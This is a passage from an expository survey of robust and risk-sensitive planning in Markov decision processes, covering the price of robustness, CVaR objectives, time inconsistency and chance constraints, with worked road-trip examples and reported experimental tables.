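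In the example with two short roads, the opponent can add a total of 0.15 to the chances of a blockage. Raising both averages to 17.5 minutes takes 0.05 for each road, or 0.1 in total, which is within the limit. Raising them to 20 minutes takes 0.2, which exceeds it. The algorithm then tries the midpoint, 18.75 minutes, which takes exactly 0.15. The coin toss therefore guarantees an average of no more than 18.75 minutes.

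Ho and colleagues compared their method with three commercial solvers and an older specialized method that works only for sets based on one kind of distance. The table gives the time in seconds to solve whole problems with such sets.

| Problem | Ho and colleagues | Older specialized method | Fastest commercial solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 states and 10 actions | 0.32 | 0.11 | 8.8 |
| Random, 100 states and 100 actions | 104 | 4,241 | 16,941 |
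| Blackjack | 78 | 30 | 1,062 |
| Taxi, a small driving game | 560 | 31 | 7,870 |

The new method was about 160 times as fast as the best commercial solver on the largest random problem. The older method was faster on all 15 standard test problems, perhaps because each action in them has few possible outcomes, but its running time grew much more quickly on the random problems.

Ho and colleagues find that solving a robust MDP with their method often takes only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary one. So for rectangular sets, the main computational obstacle is the number of states, as in ordinary planning, and a problem with 100 states is tiny.

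## What robustness costs in ordinary performance

A robust policy that a computer can find quickly may still perform too poorly in ordinary conditions to be worth using. In the two-road example, robustness added 5 minutes to a trip that otherwise averages 15. Researchers have measured how robustness changes ordinary performance in cargo loading, machine maintenance, medical treatment and simulated robots, and their results range from a loss of about a fifth to a small gain.

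### A budget for errors

The phrase "price of robustness" comes from Bertsimas and Sim's *The Price of Robustness* (2004), which deals with plans that depend on many uncertain quantities. Soyster's 1973 method gave every quantity its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead set a budget $\Gamma$ and look for the best plan that still works when any $\Gamma$ of the quantities take their worst values. A budget of zero gives the ordinary plan, and a budget that covers every quantity gives Soyster's.

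In their example, a shipper chooses among 200 items, each with a value and an estimated weight between 20 and 29. The load may not weigh more than 4,000, and the true weights can be up to 10% above or below the estimates. (A fractional budget lets one more item be partly overweight.)

| Items that may be at their heaviest | Value of the load | Value lost | Chance of overloading, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
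| 0 | 5,592 | none | about 50% |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.5% | 0.57% |
| 82 | 5,408 | 3.3% | 5 in a billion |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | 0 |

Giving up 1.5% of the value cuts the risk from about one in two to less than one in a hundred. Protection sacrifices little value partly because the shipper can leave out the least valuable items. Full protection has the same effect as lowering the weight limit by 9%, but it reduces the value by only 5.5%.

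The other reason is that independent errors largely cancel out. The budget needed for a given level of safety grows roughly with the square root of the number of items. For a risk of 0.57%, it covers 18% of 200 items but less than 2% of 20,000. But if a faulty scale understates every weight by 10%, the errors don't cancel, and only the load in the last row is safe. How much performance is lost to robustness therefore depends on whether the errors have a common cause, like the storm that blocks ten roads together.

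### Choosing a point on the curve

A planner doesn't have to choose between the best ordinary plan and the best worst case. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, score each policy by a weighted sum:

$$\lambda\times(\text{nominal return})+(1-\lambda)\times(\text{worst-case return})$$

The driver estimates the chance of a blockage at 0.1 but allows for anything from 0 to 0.3. The short road averages 15 minutes under the nominal model and 25 in the worst case, while the long road takes 20 either way. The short road therefore scores better whenever $\lambda$ is above one half.

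When only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor's algorithm finds the best policies for all values of $\lambda$ in one run, so the planner can see the whole trade-off curve before choosing a point on it. They tested it on a machine whose running cost rises and becomes less certain as it wears out, while the cost of replacing it is known. The policy with the lowest nominal cost averages about 16.8 but could cost 29.3 in the worst case. The most cautious policy averages 18.8 and costs at most 25.7. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the average cost by about 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12%.

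Uncertain transition probabilities make the compromise harder to compute, because the best action may depend on how the planner reached the current state. In Xu and Mannor's example, the planner chooses between a safe action worth 5 and a risky one worth 8 under the nominal model but 4 in the worst case. If the two cases have equal weight, the risky action scores better (8 + 4 against 5 + 5). But one of the two routes to this state is impossible under the nominal model. A planner that arrives by that route can rule out the nominal model, so only the worst case matters and the safe action is better. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot make this distinction, and keeping track of histories can make the problem intractable.

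Another compromise uses several nested uncertainty sets. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) assigns each set a level of confidence. Suppose the driver is 80% sure that the chance of a blockage is between 0.05 and 0.15, and certain that it is between 0 and 0.3. The worst-case average time for the short road is then 0.8 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 25 = 19 minutes, so the driver takes it. With only the wider range, the driver would have taken the long road.

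### Machines and patients

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) compares three kinds of policy on two small problems: an ordinary policy that is optimal for the nominal model, a robust policy that uses an s-rectangular set, and a robust policy that uses a factor-based (r-rectangular) set.

One problem is deciding when to repair a machine that gradually deteriorates. The other is choosing a patient's drug dose, where higher doses count as more invasive and earn a smaller reward as long as the patient lives. In the results below, each estimated probability can be wrong by up to 0.09, and returns are scaled so that the ordinary policy earns 100 under the nominal model. The last column gives the average return across 10,000 models with random errors.

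| Policy | Nominal model | Worst model, factor-based set | Worst model, s-rectangular set | Random models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: ordinary and factor-based (identical) | 100 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 97.6 |
| Machine: s-rectangular | 97.8 | | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| Patient: ordinary | 100 | 35.6 | 31.5 | |
| Patient: factor-based | 92.9 | 36.6 | | 73.8 |
| Patient: s-rectangular | 89.6 | | 38.7 | 64.9 |

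For the machine, the factor-based method chose the ordinary policy, so performance didn't change. The s-rectangular policy scored 2.2 points lower than the ordinary policy under the nominal model and 1.2 points higher in the worst case. It also did worse when the errors were random, so it is a poor choice unless the worst case is a real possibility.

The patient's results are much more sensitive to errors. The ordinary policy loses about two thirds of its return in the worst case, probably because death is permanent, whereas a machine can be repaired, so a small extra risk at each step adds up. The patient problem also gives more weight to the distant future. The s-rectangular policy raises the worst-case return by 7.2 points, or 23%, but lowers the return under the nominal model by 10.4 points. The factor-based policy lowers the nominal return by 7.1 points and raises its own worst case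 by only 0.9.

The factor-based policies did better on random models in both problems, which Goyal and Grand-Clément take as evidence that their sets are less pessimistic. But linking the states may not be the reason, because the two sets in this experiment contain different models, and with rewards like these a suitable rectangular set would give the same worst-case scores.

### Training in altered simulators

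A walking robot has far too many states for calculations like these, so engineers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. They have two common ways to make such a policy robust.

In **adversarial training**, a program learns to disturb the policy being trained, for example by pushing a simulated robot when it is least stable. The program earns reward when the policy fails, and a limit on its force keeps the task possible. The two take turns learning, so the disturbances keep shifting towards the policy's current weaknesses.

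In **domain randomization**, the simulator draws new values for physical quantities such as mass and friction on each attempt. Training rewards the policy's average performance across these versions of the simulator, so it does not specifically prepare the policy for the worst one.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that adversarial training is often unstable and that randomization wastes effort by treating all versions alike. Part of their own method, RAPO, lies between averaging over the versions and preparing only for the worst. It trains on a fixed collection of simulators and chooses simulator $k$ with a probability proportional to

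$$\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the simulator's initial weight and $h_k$ estimates how well the current policy does in it. If $\beta$ is zero, this is ordinary randomization, and as $\beta$ grows, training concentrates on the hardest simulator. With two equally weighted simulators in which the policy scores 10 and 8, a $\beta$ of 0.5 devotes 73% of the training to the harder one. RAPO also gives extra weight to bad outcomes within each attempt.

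The test used a simulated drone that has to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. In the altered conditions, the load is at least twice as heavy and the cable at least twice as long as in training, and the random forces can be twice as strong. PPO is a standard learning algorithm with no protection against such changes, and EPOpt trains on the worst share of simulated outcomes.

| Method | Average error, normal conditions | Average error, altered conditions | Crashes, altered conditions |
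|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Adversarial training | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

In normal conditions, robustness increased the error by between 1% for RAPO and 21% for EPOpt. The methods with larger increases did not protect better, since plain randomization increased the error less than adversarial training or EPOpt and led to fewer crashes than either. The errors exclude flights that crashed, so they understate how badly PPO does in altered conditions. RAPO also needs more computation for each training step, which the table doesn't show.

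Robust methods look less impressive in a broader comparison. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 robust and 6 standard learning methods on simulated walking, object handling, navigation and driving. The 220 test conditions included changes to the physics, faulty sensors, altered commands and delays. Some disturbances were random, and others were chosen to do the most harm, a kind of test that an earlier benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), classes as harder.

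The robust methods scored higher on average at all four levels of disturbance. Their lead fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest, on a scale that sets two reference scores for each task at 0 and 100. The lead should have grown instead if robust methods simply gave up ordinary performance for safety. But some of the robust methods build on stronger learning algorithms than others, so part of the lead may come from those algorithms rather than from robustness.

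Disturbances did much more damage in combination. Chen and colleagues took the strongest method that learns by interacting with a simulator and the strongest that learns from a fixed set of data, and exposed each to several disturbances at once. Both fell below half of their undisturbed scores. The pessimists assume that the performance lost by keeping a safety margin is tolerable. These experiments mostly support that, but a planner can give up ordinary performance and still get little protection.

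A policy can also score well and still have drawbacks that the score doesn't measure. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, a policy trained with domain randomization and one trained with an explicit safety limit both scored 99.6%. The safety-trained policy kept the strain on the arm's joints within the allowed limit in 84% of attempts, while the domain-randomized policy never did.

### The cost in data

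Robustness may also require more data, because the planner has to prepare for models it has never sampled. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a planner that can draw samples from the nominal model for every state and action, and asks how many it needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case return. The number depends on how the planner measures the distance between models.

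Ignoring constants and logarithms, an ordinary MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions requires

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. If the uncertainty set limits the total variation to $\sigma$, the robust problem never needs more samples than this. Once $\sigma$ exceeds $1-\gamma$, it needs fewer, by a factor of $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, a fifth of the samples are enough. An opponent that can move half the probability to the worst state at every step makes all states nearly equally bad, so the planner doesn't need to know precisely how they differ.

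Under the chi-squared divergence, another common measure, the robust problem can instead need more samples than the ordinary one. This divergence adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability. When the limit on it is about 1, the robust problem needs $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples, which is 10 times as many for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and 100 times as many for 0.99.

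The two-road example suggests why. If the short road is blocked one day in a hundred, a driver who watches it for 50 mornings has a 61% chance of never seeing it blocked, and would then estimate the probability of a blockage as zero.

| Uncertainty set | Worst average, true chance of 0.01 | Worst average, estimated chance of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation up to 0.1 | 15.5 min | 15 min |
| Chi-squared divergence up to 1 | 15.5 min | 10 min |

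With total variation, the opponent can add 0.1 to the chance of a jam whatever the estimate is, so it hardly matters if the estimate misses this rare event. With chi-squared divergence, the opponent can raise a chance of 0.01 to 0.11 but cannot raise a chance of zero, so the worst case depends heavily on events that are too rare to show up in a small sample.

Shi and colleagues describe robustness under total variation as requiring almost no extra data, but a planner that learns a very cautious policy from few samples can still perform much worse under ordinary conditions by using it.

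### When robustness is free

A robust policy can never outperform the ordinary policy under the nominal model, because the ordinary policy is by definition the best one for that model. If a robust policy does better in ordinary conditions, either training failed to find the best ordinary policy or the nominal model is wrong.

Training often does fall short. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a robust method that matched or beat its competitors in the undisturbed versions of five simulated control tasks and learned at least as fast. It also matched or beat them in nearly all the tests with altered physics. RAPO also sometimes beat PPO in the nominal version of a walking task. Kim and Sreenath attribute this to steadier learning, because their way of weighting outcomes reduces random variation in the updates. Robustness then works like regularization, which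 restricts a learning program to keep it from fitting noise.

Planners often simplify a large problem by treating groups of similar states as one, which introduces errors. Petrik and Subramanian (2014) show in *RAAM* that making such a planner robust reduces the bound on its loss by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 for a discount factor of 0.95. A tighter bound does not guarantee a better result in every problem. Experimental results are mixed. In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025), giving extra weight to bad outcomes improved the performance of one simulated walking robot that learned from fixed data but worsened that of a hopping one.

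An inaccurate nominal model can make a robust plan look slower when it actually saves time. Suppose a driver has watched the short road for ten mornings without seeing a jam. The estimated chance of a blockage is zero, so the long road seems 10 minutes slower. But the 95% Wilson interval for that chance extends to 0.28, so a robust driver takes the long road. If the true chance is 0.25, the short road averages 22.5 minutes, and the robust driver saves an average of 2.5 minutes a day.

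The same applies to a robot that learns in a simulator and then works in the real world, where ordinary conditions already differ from those in training. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with a simulated running robot. The robust method earned less reward than its competitors during training, when the simulator disturbed the robot's movements. In a test with somewhat milder disturbances, it earned the most while staying within its safety limit, so comparing only the training scores would have led to the wrong choice of method.

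Robustness also doesn't reduce ordinary performance when the same plan is best under both the nominal model and the worst-case model, as with the machine that needs repairs. The driver faces a trade-off only if the estimated chance of a blockage is below 0.2 and the top of the range is above 0.2.

More data narrows the range of models a robust planner must guard against. A more capable planner would presumably estimate and learn better, so it should give up less ordinary performance to protect against its own errors. But even a perfect model doesn't prevent bad luck, and a driver who wants no chance of being caught in a rare traffic jam still has to take the longer road.

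## Objectives that weigh the worst outcomes

A planner that minimises the average time takes the short road and accepts the risk of a jam, because 15 minutes is less than 20. A more capable planner with the same objective makes the same choice.

In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that shortens its average trip by accepting a small chance of a collision. Suppose its designers count a collision as 10,000 lost minutes. If a manoeuvre saves one minute per trip but causes a collision once in 20,000 trips, the collisions add only half a minute per trip on average, so a planner that looks only at the average adopts it. The designers could raise the penalty, but they would then need to know the right penalty for every kind of disaster. Risk-sensitive planning replaces the average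 with a score that depends on how the outcomes are spread.

### Ways to score a risky plan

A variance penalty adds a multiple of the variance to the average. The short road's travel time has a variance of 0.9 × 5² + 0.1 × 45² = 225, so with a multiplier $c$ its score is $15 + 225c$ minutes, and the planner prefers the long road if $c$ is above about 0.022. But variance also penalises outcomes that are better than average. Suppose a third road takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth. It is never slower than the long road, but with $c = 0.1$ it scores 20.5 against the long road's 20, so the planner rejects it.

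Exponential utility gives long trips a weight that grows exponentially. The score of a travel time $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta T}\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average and a larger $\beta$ means more caution. With $\beta = 0.05$, an hour in a jam weighs 12 times as much as a clear run, and the short road scores 25 minutes. The long road wins for any $\beta$ above about 0.03. This score is convenient in problems with many steps. Time already lost multiplies the weight of every remaining option by the same factor, so it has no effect on which option is best. But few passengers could say what $\beta$ they want.

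Value at risk (VaR) at share $a$ is the travel time that the driver exceeds on at most a share $a$ of days. At a share of 20%, the short road's VaR is 10 minutes, and it would still be 10 minutes if every jam lasted ten hours. A planner that optimises a single VaR may therefore fail to avoid catastrophes, as Luo and Delage (2026) point out in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*.

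Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the whole of the worst share $a$. If $a$ is at least 0.1, the worst days include all the jams and some clear days, so the short road's CVaR is

$$\frac{0.1\times 60+(a-0.1)\times 10}{a}=10+\frac{5}{a}$$

minutes. This is the ordinary average of 15 when $a$ is 1 and the full 60 minutes when $a$ is 0.1. The long road wins for any $a$ below one half.

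| Score | Short road | Long road |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 15 min | 20 min |
| Average plus 0.1 × variance | 37.5 | 20 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 25 min | 20 min |
| VaR, worst 20% | 10 min | 20 min |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 35 min | 20 min |

In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to calculate CVaR without first working out which outcomes belong to the tail:

$$\text{CVaR}_a(T)=\min_{y}\Bigl\{\,y+\frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(T-y,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

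Here $y$ is a trial threshold, and the second term adds a penalty for the time a trip takes beyond it. For the short road and the worst 20% of days, a threshold of 10 gives 10 + 5 × (0.1 × 50) = 35 minutes, while thresholds of 0 and 20 give 75 and 40 minutes. The best threshold is always the VaR. The formula is useful because, once $y$ is fixed, the planner only has to minimise an ordinary average, the average overshoot.

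### The equivalence with robust planning

A robust calculation gives the same number. If the chance of a blockage can rise from 0.1 to $0.1/a$, the short road's worst average is $10 + 50\times 0.1/a$, or $10 + 5/a$. For example, a driver who is certain that the chance is 0.1, but cares only about the worst third of days, scores the short road at 25 minutes, as did a robust driver who allowed for any chance up to 0.3.

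Grand-Clément describes the connection between risk-averse and robust planning as well known. For CVaR, its general form is

$$\text{CVaR}_a(T)=\max_{Q}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[T]\;:\;Q(\tau)\le \frac{P(\tau)}{a}\ \text{for every trajectory } \tau\Bigr\}$$

where a trajectory is one complete course of events, $P$ is the nominal model and $Q$ is the model that an imaginary opponent puts in its place. The opponent can multiply the probability of any trajectory by up to $1/a$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. Its best choice is to move all the probability onto the worst share $a$.

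The same margin therefore covers both bad luck and some error in the estimated probabilities. It doesn't cover events that were assigned zero probability, such as the bridge collapse, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

This uncertainty set is not rectangular, because the limit applies to the whole trajectory. Suppose the driver takes two short roads in a row, each independently blocked with probability 0.1, and cares about the worst 10% of days. The opponent can multiply the probability of a whole trajectory by at most 10. Making the first jam certain uses up this limit, so the second road keeps its ordinary average of 15 minutes, and the CVaR is 60 + 15 = 75 minutes. A rectangular set would let the opponent multiply by 10 at each road, making both jams certain and the trip 120 minutes long, even though both roads are blocked on only one day in a hundred.

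### Plans that stop looking best

If a plan minimises the average from the start, the rest of it also minimises the average from every later point the planner might reach. Plans that minimise CVaR don't always have this property. Suppose the driver first takes a ferry, which is an hour late one day in ten, and then chooses between the two roads. The driver wants the lowest average over the worst 20% of days.

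| If the ferry is on time | If the ferry is late | Average | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long road | Short road | 25.5 min | 47.5 min |
| Long road | Long road | 26 min | 50 min |
| Short road | Short road | 21 min | 65 min |
| Short road | Long road | 21.5 min | 67.5 min |

The best plan is to take the short road only after a late ferry. A day with a late ferry is among the worst 20% whatever happens next, so only the average of the remaining time matters, and the short road has the better average. But a driver who gets off the late ferry and recalculates the CVaR for only the rest of the trip finds that it is 35 minutes for the short road and 20 for the long one. The driver then takes the long road, which raises the CVaR of the whole trip from 47.5 minutes to 50. Economists and control theorists call this time inconsistency.

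The late-ferry driver's gamble follows from the objective, though it may look reckless. By contrast, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* explains that a planner becomes more careful after a run of good luck, because it now has a good result to lose.

Static CVaR, the kind used so far, applies to the total over the whole task. Nested CVaR avoids the inconsistency by reapplying the measure at every step to what lies ahead. The planner can then work backwards with a Bellman equation, as in an ordinary MDP. However, the result need not describe the tail of any quantity that matters for the task, and Muni and colleagues note that it often leads to excessive caution.

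Nested CVaR can be excessively cautious, as a route with ten junctions shows. Each junction has a short road and a long road, jams are independent, and the driver cares about the worst 40% of days. The CVaR of a single short road is 22.5 minutes, while a long road takes 20, so a driver who uses nested CVaR takes all ten long roads and needs 200 minutes. Ten short roads take 150 minutes on average, and 194 on average over the worst 40% of days. Nested CVaR therefore makes the driver slower both on average and over the bad days it was meant to improve. The driver is in effect planning for bad luck at every junction, as with a rectangular uncertainty set.

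If a system runs indefinitely, its designer must also decide what counts as one outcome. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises the CVaR of the cost in a single period, such as a day, once the system has settled down. This suits an operator who wants costly days to be rare and mild. But the measure doesn't distinguish ten bad days spread over a year from ten in a row, and a reserve of money or fuel that would last through the scattered days could run out if they were consecutive.

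### Keeping a running budget

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that a planner optimizing static CVaR can track one number alongside the ordinary state instead of remembering its whole history. Their method fixes the threshold $y$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, treats it as a budget, and subtracts each loss as it occurs. The extra number is the remaining budget.

With a threshold of 20 minutes, the ferry example works as follows:

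1. If the ferry is on time, the driver has 20 minutes left. The long road uses exactly that. The short road overshoots by 40 minutes one day in ten, or 4 minutes on average, so the driver takes the long road.
2. If the ferry is an hour late, the budget is −40. Every further minute is overshoot, so the driver takes the road with the lower average. The total overshoot averages 55 minutes with the short road and 60 with the long one.
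3. The average overshoot over all days is 0.1 × 55 = 5.5 minutes, which gives a score of 20 + 5.5/0.2 = 47.5.

The planner repeats this for other thresholds and keeps the best. The plan no longer seems inconsistent, because the driver who gets off the late ferry still remembers the budget.

Both CVaR planning and the "lightning does not strike twice" method add a number to the state. A CVaR planner only has to add up its own losses, but the second method requires the planner to observe which model the opponent chose at each step. Grand-Clément calls this requirement an important limitation.

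Bäuerle and Ott's version penalizes overshoot only at the end, so a learning program gets no feedback until the task is over. Bounded value functions are the natural ones to work with, but for tasks without an end, the only one that solves their equation is zero in every state, which is useless for choosing actions. Muni and colleagues fix both problems by penalizing overshoot as soon as it occurs. When the ferry is late and the budget falls from 20 to −40, the planner immediately receives a 40-minute penalty. The short road then adds 15 on average, so the total is still 55.

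The budget can take any value, so a program has to round it to a grid, which multiplies the number of states by the number of grid points. Muni and colleagues used 5,000 budget levels for a small simulated map where a robot must reach a goal without driving into craters. However, a single run produces the best policy for every value of $a$. Their robot switched from a short corridor beside the craters to a longer, safer route as $a$ fell from 0.6 to 0.5.

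In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a different extra number, the share of the tail that the opponent has assigned to the current branch of events. Their method finds the best action for each share. Researchers used it widely until Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that it optimises the wrong quantity and can miss the best policy.

A small variation on the two-road example shows the flaw. Suppose a diversion sends the driver along a road that always takes 15 minutes on half of all days, and on the other half the driver reaches the usual junction. The driver cares about the worst half of days. At the junction, the long road gives a CVaR of 20 minutes and the short road gives 19.5.

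In Chow and colleagues' calculation, the opponent first decides what weight $q$ to put on the junction days, and the driver then picks the better road for that $q$. If $q$ is at least 0.1, the average is $15+5q$ with the long road and $20-5q$ with the short one. The opponent's best choice is $q = 0.5$, so the calculation gives 17.5 minutes. But a real driver has to choose a road without knowing $q$. The opponent can then choose $q = 1$ against the long road and $q = 0.1$ against the short road, which gives the true figures of 20 and 19.5. No plan achieves 17.5 minutes, and a finer grid doesn't change this.

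### Learning from the tail

A program that learns by trial and error usually has a critic, a component that estimates how well each action will turn out. An ordinary critic estimates the average outcome, while a distributional critic estimates the whole distribution, often as a list of quantiles. For example, to find the travel time that 90% of trips stay below, it raises its estimate by 0.9 of a small step after every trip longer than the estimate and lowers it by 0.1 of a step after every shorter one. These adjustments balance when one trip in ten is longer than the estimate. The CVaR is then the average of the quantiles in the tail.

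Many programs choose, in every state, the action whose remaining outcomes have the best CVaR. This repeats the mistake of the driver at the ferry. Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the resulting policy is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. The method in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* avoids this problem by adding the reward collected so far to the state. It uses the critic's estimate of the distribution of returns from the start of the task to set the threshold, improves the policy for that threshold, and repeats. In a simulated trading task, choosing by the CVaR of the remaining outcomes in each state led to more conservative policies with lower average returns.

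CVaR policy gradients do not use a critic. The program does a batch of runs with its current policy, keeps the worst fraction $a$ of them, and adjusts the policy to make the worst of these less likely. This discards most of the data. With $a = 0.1$ and batches of 20 runs, the size Luo and Delage use, the program learns from only two runs per batch.

The discarded runs are also the most useful for learning. If a program early in training happens to reach the goal, that run is not among the worst, so the program doesn't learn to repeat it. Greenberg and colleagues named this "blindness to success" in 2022. Learning can stop altogether if all the bad runs hit the time limit and get the same score, because the adjustment depends on how far each bad run falls below the edge of the tail, and that distance is then zero.

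Researchers have since proposed several repairs:

- Greenberg and colleagues sample dangerous conditions more often, which requires control over the randomness in the simulator.
- A method published in 2024 mixes an ordinary policy with a cautious one. It works mainly when the two would choose the same action in most states.
- Kim and Min train a second program to predict whether a run will end in the tail, and weight its rewards accordingly.
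- Mead and colleagues cap every run's return at the edge of the tail and use all the runs. Without discounting, their step-by-step rewards are the same as those of Muni and colleagues. The difficulty is that the program needs to know where the edge will be for the best policy.
- Luo and Delage add a term that improves the individual quantiles in the tail. Unlike CVaR, a quantile has a valid step-by-step equation, so every run contributes.

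Luo and Delage tested most of these in a maze where the shortest path crosses a square with a random reward, which has the same average as the reward for any other step but a very large spread. The plain CVaR gradient never learned a reasonable policy. Capping the returns produced good scores but didn't find the safe path in every run, while their own method found it quickly and reliably. They also simulated a Moon landing in which one half of the ground gave an extra reward that was random but zero on average. Only their method learned to land almost always on the other half. A cautious policy gives up little average reward in these tests, so they mainly measure whether a program can learn to be careful at all.

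Even the best algorithm needs more experience to learn about rare outcomes. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, studies the total shortfall, compared with the best policy, that a program builds up while it learns. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ attempts at the task, this grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{a}}$$

once $K$ is large enough. For the worst 10% of cases, the program therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same average shortfall as for the ordinary mean. Only about one attempt in ten falls in that tail. An existing lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general.

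### What caution cost in experiments

The clearest trade-off appears in a portfolio test in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*. Programs learned from market data how to divide money between an American share index, gold and cash. The test used the last fifth of a record from 2005 to 2024, split into periods of about three months. In the results below, a random policy scores 0 on average and the expert policy that supplied the training data scores 100. The objective is a weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR over the worst 20% of periods.

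| Weight on CVaR | Mean return | Average of worst 20% | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 0.8 | 24.3% |
| 60% | 94.3 | 11.7 | 21.2% |
| 80% | 84.5 | 30.7 | 15.3% |
| 100% | 87.4 | 33.2 | 24.5% |

Giving up about an eighth of the mean return raised the tail score from almost nothing to 33. But with all the weight on CVaR, the tail score had a standard deviation of 41 across training runs. The largest fall from a peak was also no smaller than with ordinary training, since several moderately bad periods in a row can do as much damage as one very bad one. A weight of 80% gave nearly the same tail score with less than half the variation, and reduced the largest fall by more than a third.

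Other tasks in the same work show no trade-off. These programs put 60% to 80% of the weight on CVaR, which is calculated over the worst 10% of cases for the patients and the worst 20% for the robots.

| Task | Ordinary: mean | Ordinary: tail | Risk-sensitive: mean | Risk-sensitive: tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment, fixed data | 71.8 | 37.3 | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| Running robot, learning by trial | 82.2 | 76.4 | 97.7 | 93.3 |
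| Hopping robot, fixed data | 68.3 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 43.4 |

The patients and the running robot did better on both measures, so ordinary training had not reached the best average here either. The running robot faced a 10% chance of a large penalty at each step above a speed limit, so slowing down may have improved its average as well as its worst outcomes. The hopping robot probably did worse because the program has few examples from which to estimate the worst outcomes and was therefore adjusting its policy to noise.

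*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to a separate safety cost instead of the return. In one test, a program manages a building's heating, cooling and battery and must prepare for rare power cuts. The program has to limit the building's demand on the grid while keeping a measure of discomfort below 720. SAC-Lagrangian applies the discomfort limit to the average month, while WCSAC and ORAC apply it to the worst 5% of months.

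| Program | Grid score (nearer zero is better) | Mean discomfort | Discomfort, worst 5% | Time outside comfort range during power cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 | 73% |
| WCSAC | −1,417 | 623 | 700 | 70% |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 | 65% |

Compared with the ordinary program, WCSAC reduced the worst discomfort by 19%, but its grid score was more than twice as bad. The score was worse partly because WCSAC met the limit, which SAC-Lagrangian exceeded even on average. Most of WCSAC's extra comfort came when the grid was working, and it gained surprisingly little during the power cuts. Caution reduced performance much less in a navigation task with obstacles, where ORAC gave up 7% of the reward and cut the cost over the worst quarter of runs from 31 to 10.

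Another of their tests is a maze with a short path and a long one. The short path usually has a safety cost of 2, but the cost is 20 if a guard is present. The long path always has a safety cost of 4. The limit is 5 over the worst 5% of runs, so only the long path is acceptable. The ordinary program always took the short path. WCSAC learned to take the long path in 60% of training runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, but in only 30% when the chance was 10%. In the other training runs, it took neither path and never reached the goal.

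McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to overcautious exploration, because WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long path. ORAC uses the same cautious objective but evaluates uncertain actions optimistically during training. It found the long path in 100% and 80% of training runs.

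## Limits on the probability of failure

Operators often prefer to limit how often a plan fails rather than limit an average over its worst runs. A chance constraint is an upper limit on the probability of failure, and the planner saves as much time, fuel or money as it can without exceeding that limit. Charnes and Cooper introduced the idea in 1959.

If a trip fails when it takes more than 30 minutes, the short road fails one day in ten and the long road never fails. A 5% limit on the probability of failure rules out the short road, so the driver needs 20 minutes. A 10% limit allows the short road, and the average drops to 15 minutes. If the limit only has to hold over many days, a driver with a 5% limit can also toss a coin every morning to choose the road, which gives an average of 17.5 minutes and a failure on 5% of days.

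Like VaR, a chance constraint takes no account of how badly a trip fails, which is a reason to limit the CVaR instead.

### Limits and penalties

A planner can also discourage failure by adding a penalty for it to the average travel time. If each failure counts as 40 extra minutes, the short road scores 15 + 4 = 19 minutes and the driver takes it. But the risk the driver will accept then depends on how long the other road takes. If the chance of a jam is $p$, the short road scores $10 + 90p$, so the driver accepts a risk of up to 11% when the long road takes 20 minutes, and up to 20% when it takes 28.

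In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) measured this effect with a simulated vehicle that had to cross a square. They placed an obstacle at random in each of 100 runs.

| Penalty | Average path length | Lowest risk | Average risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
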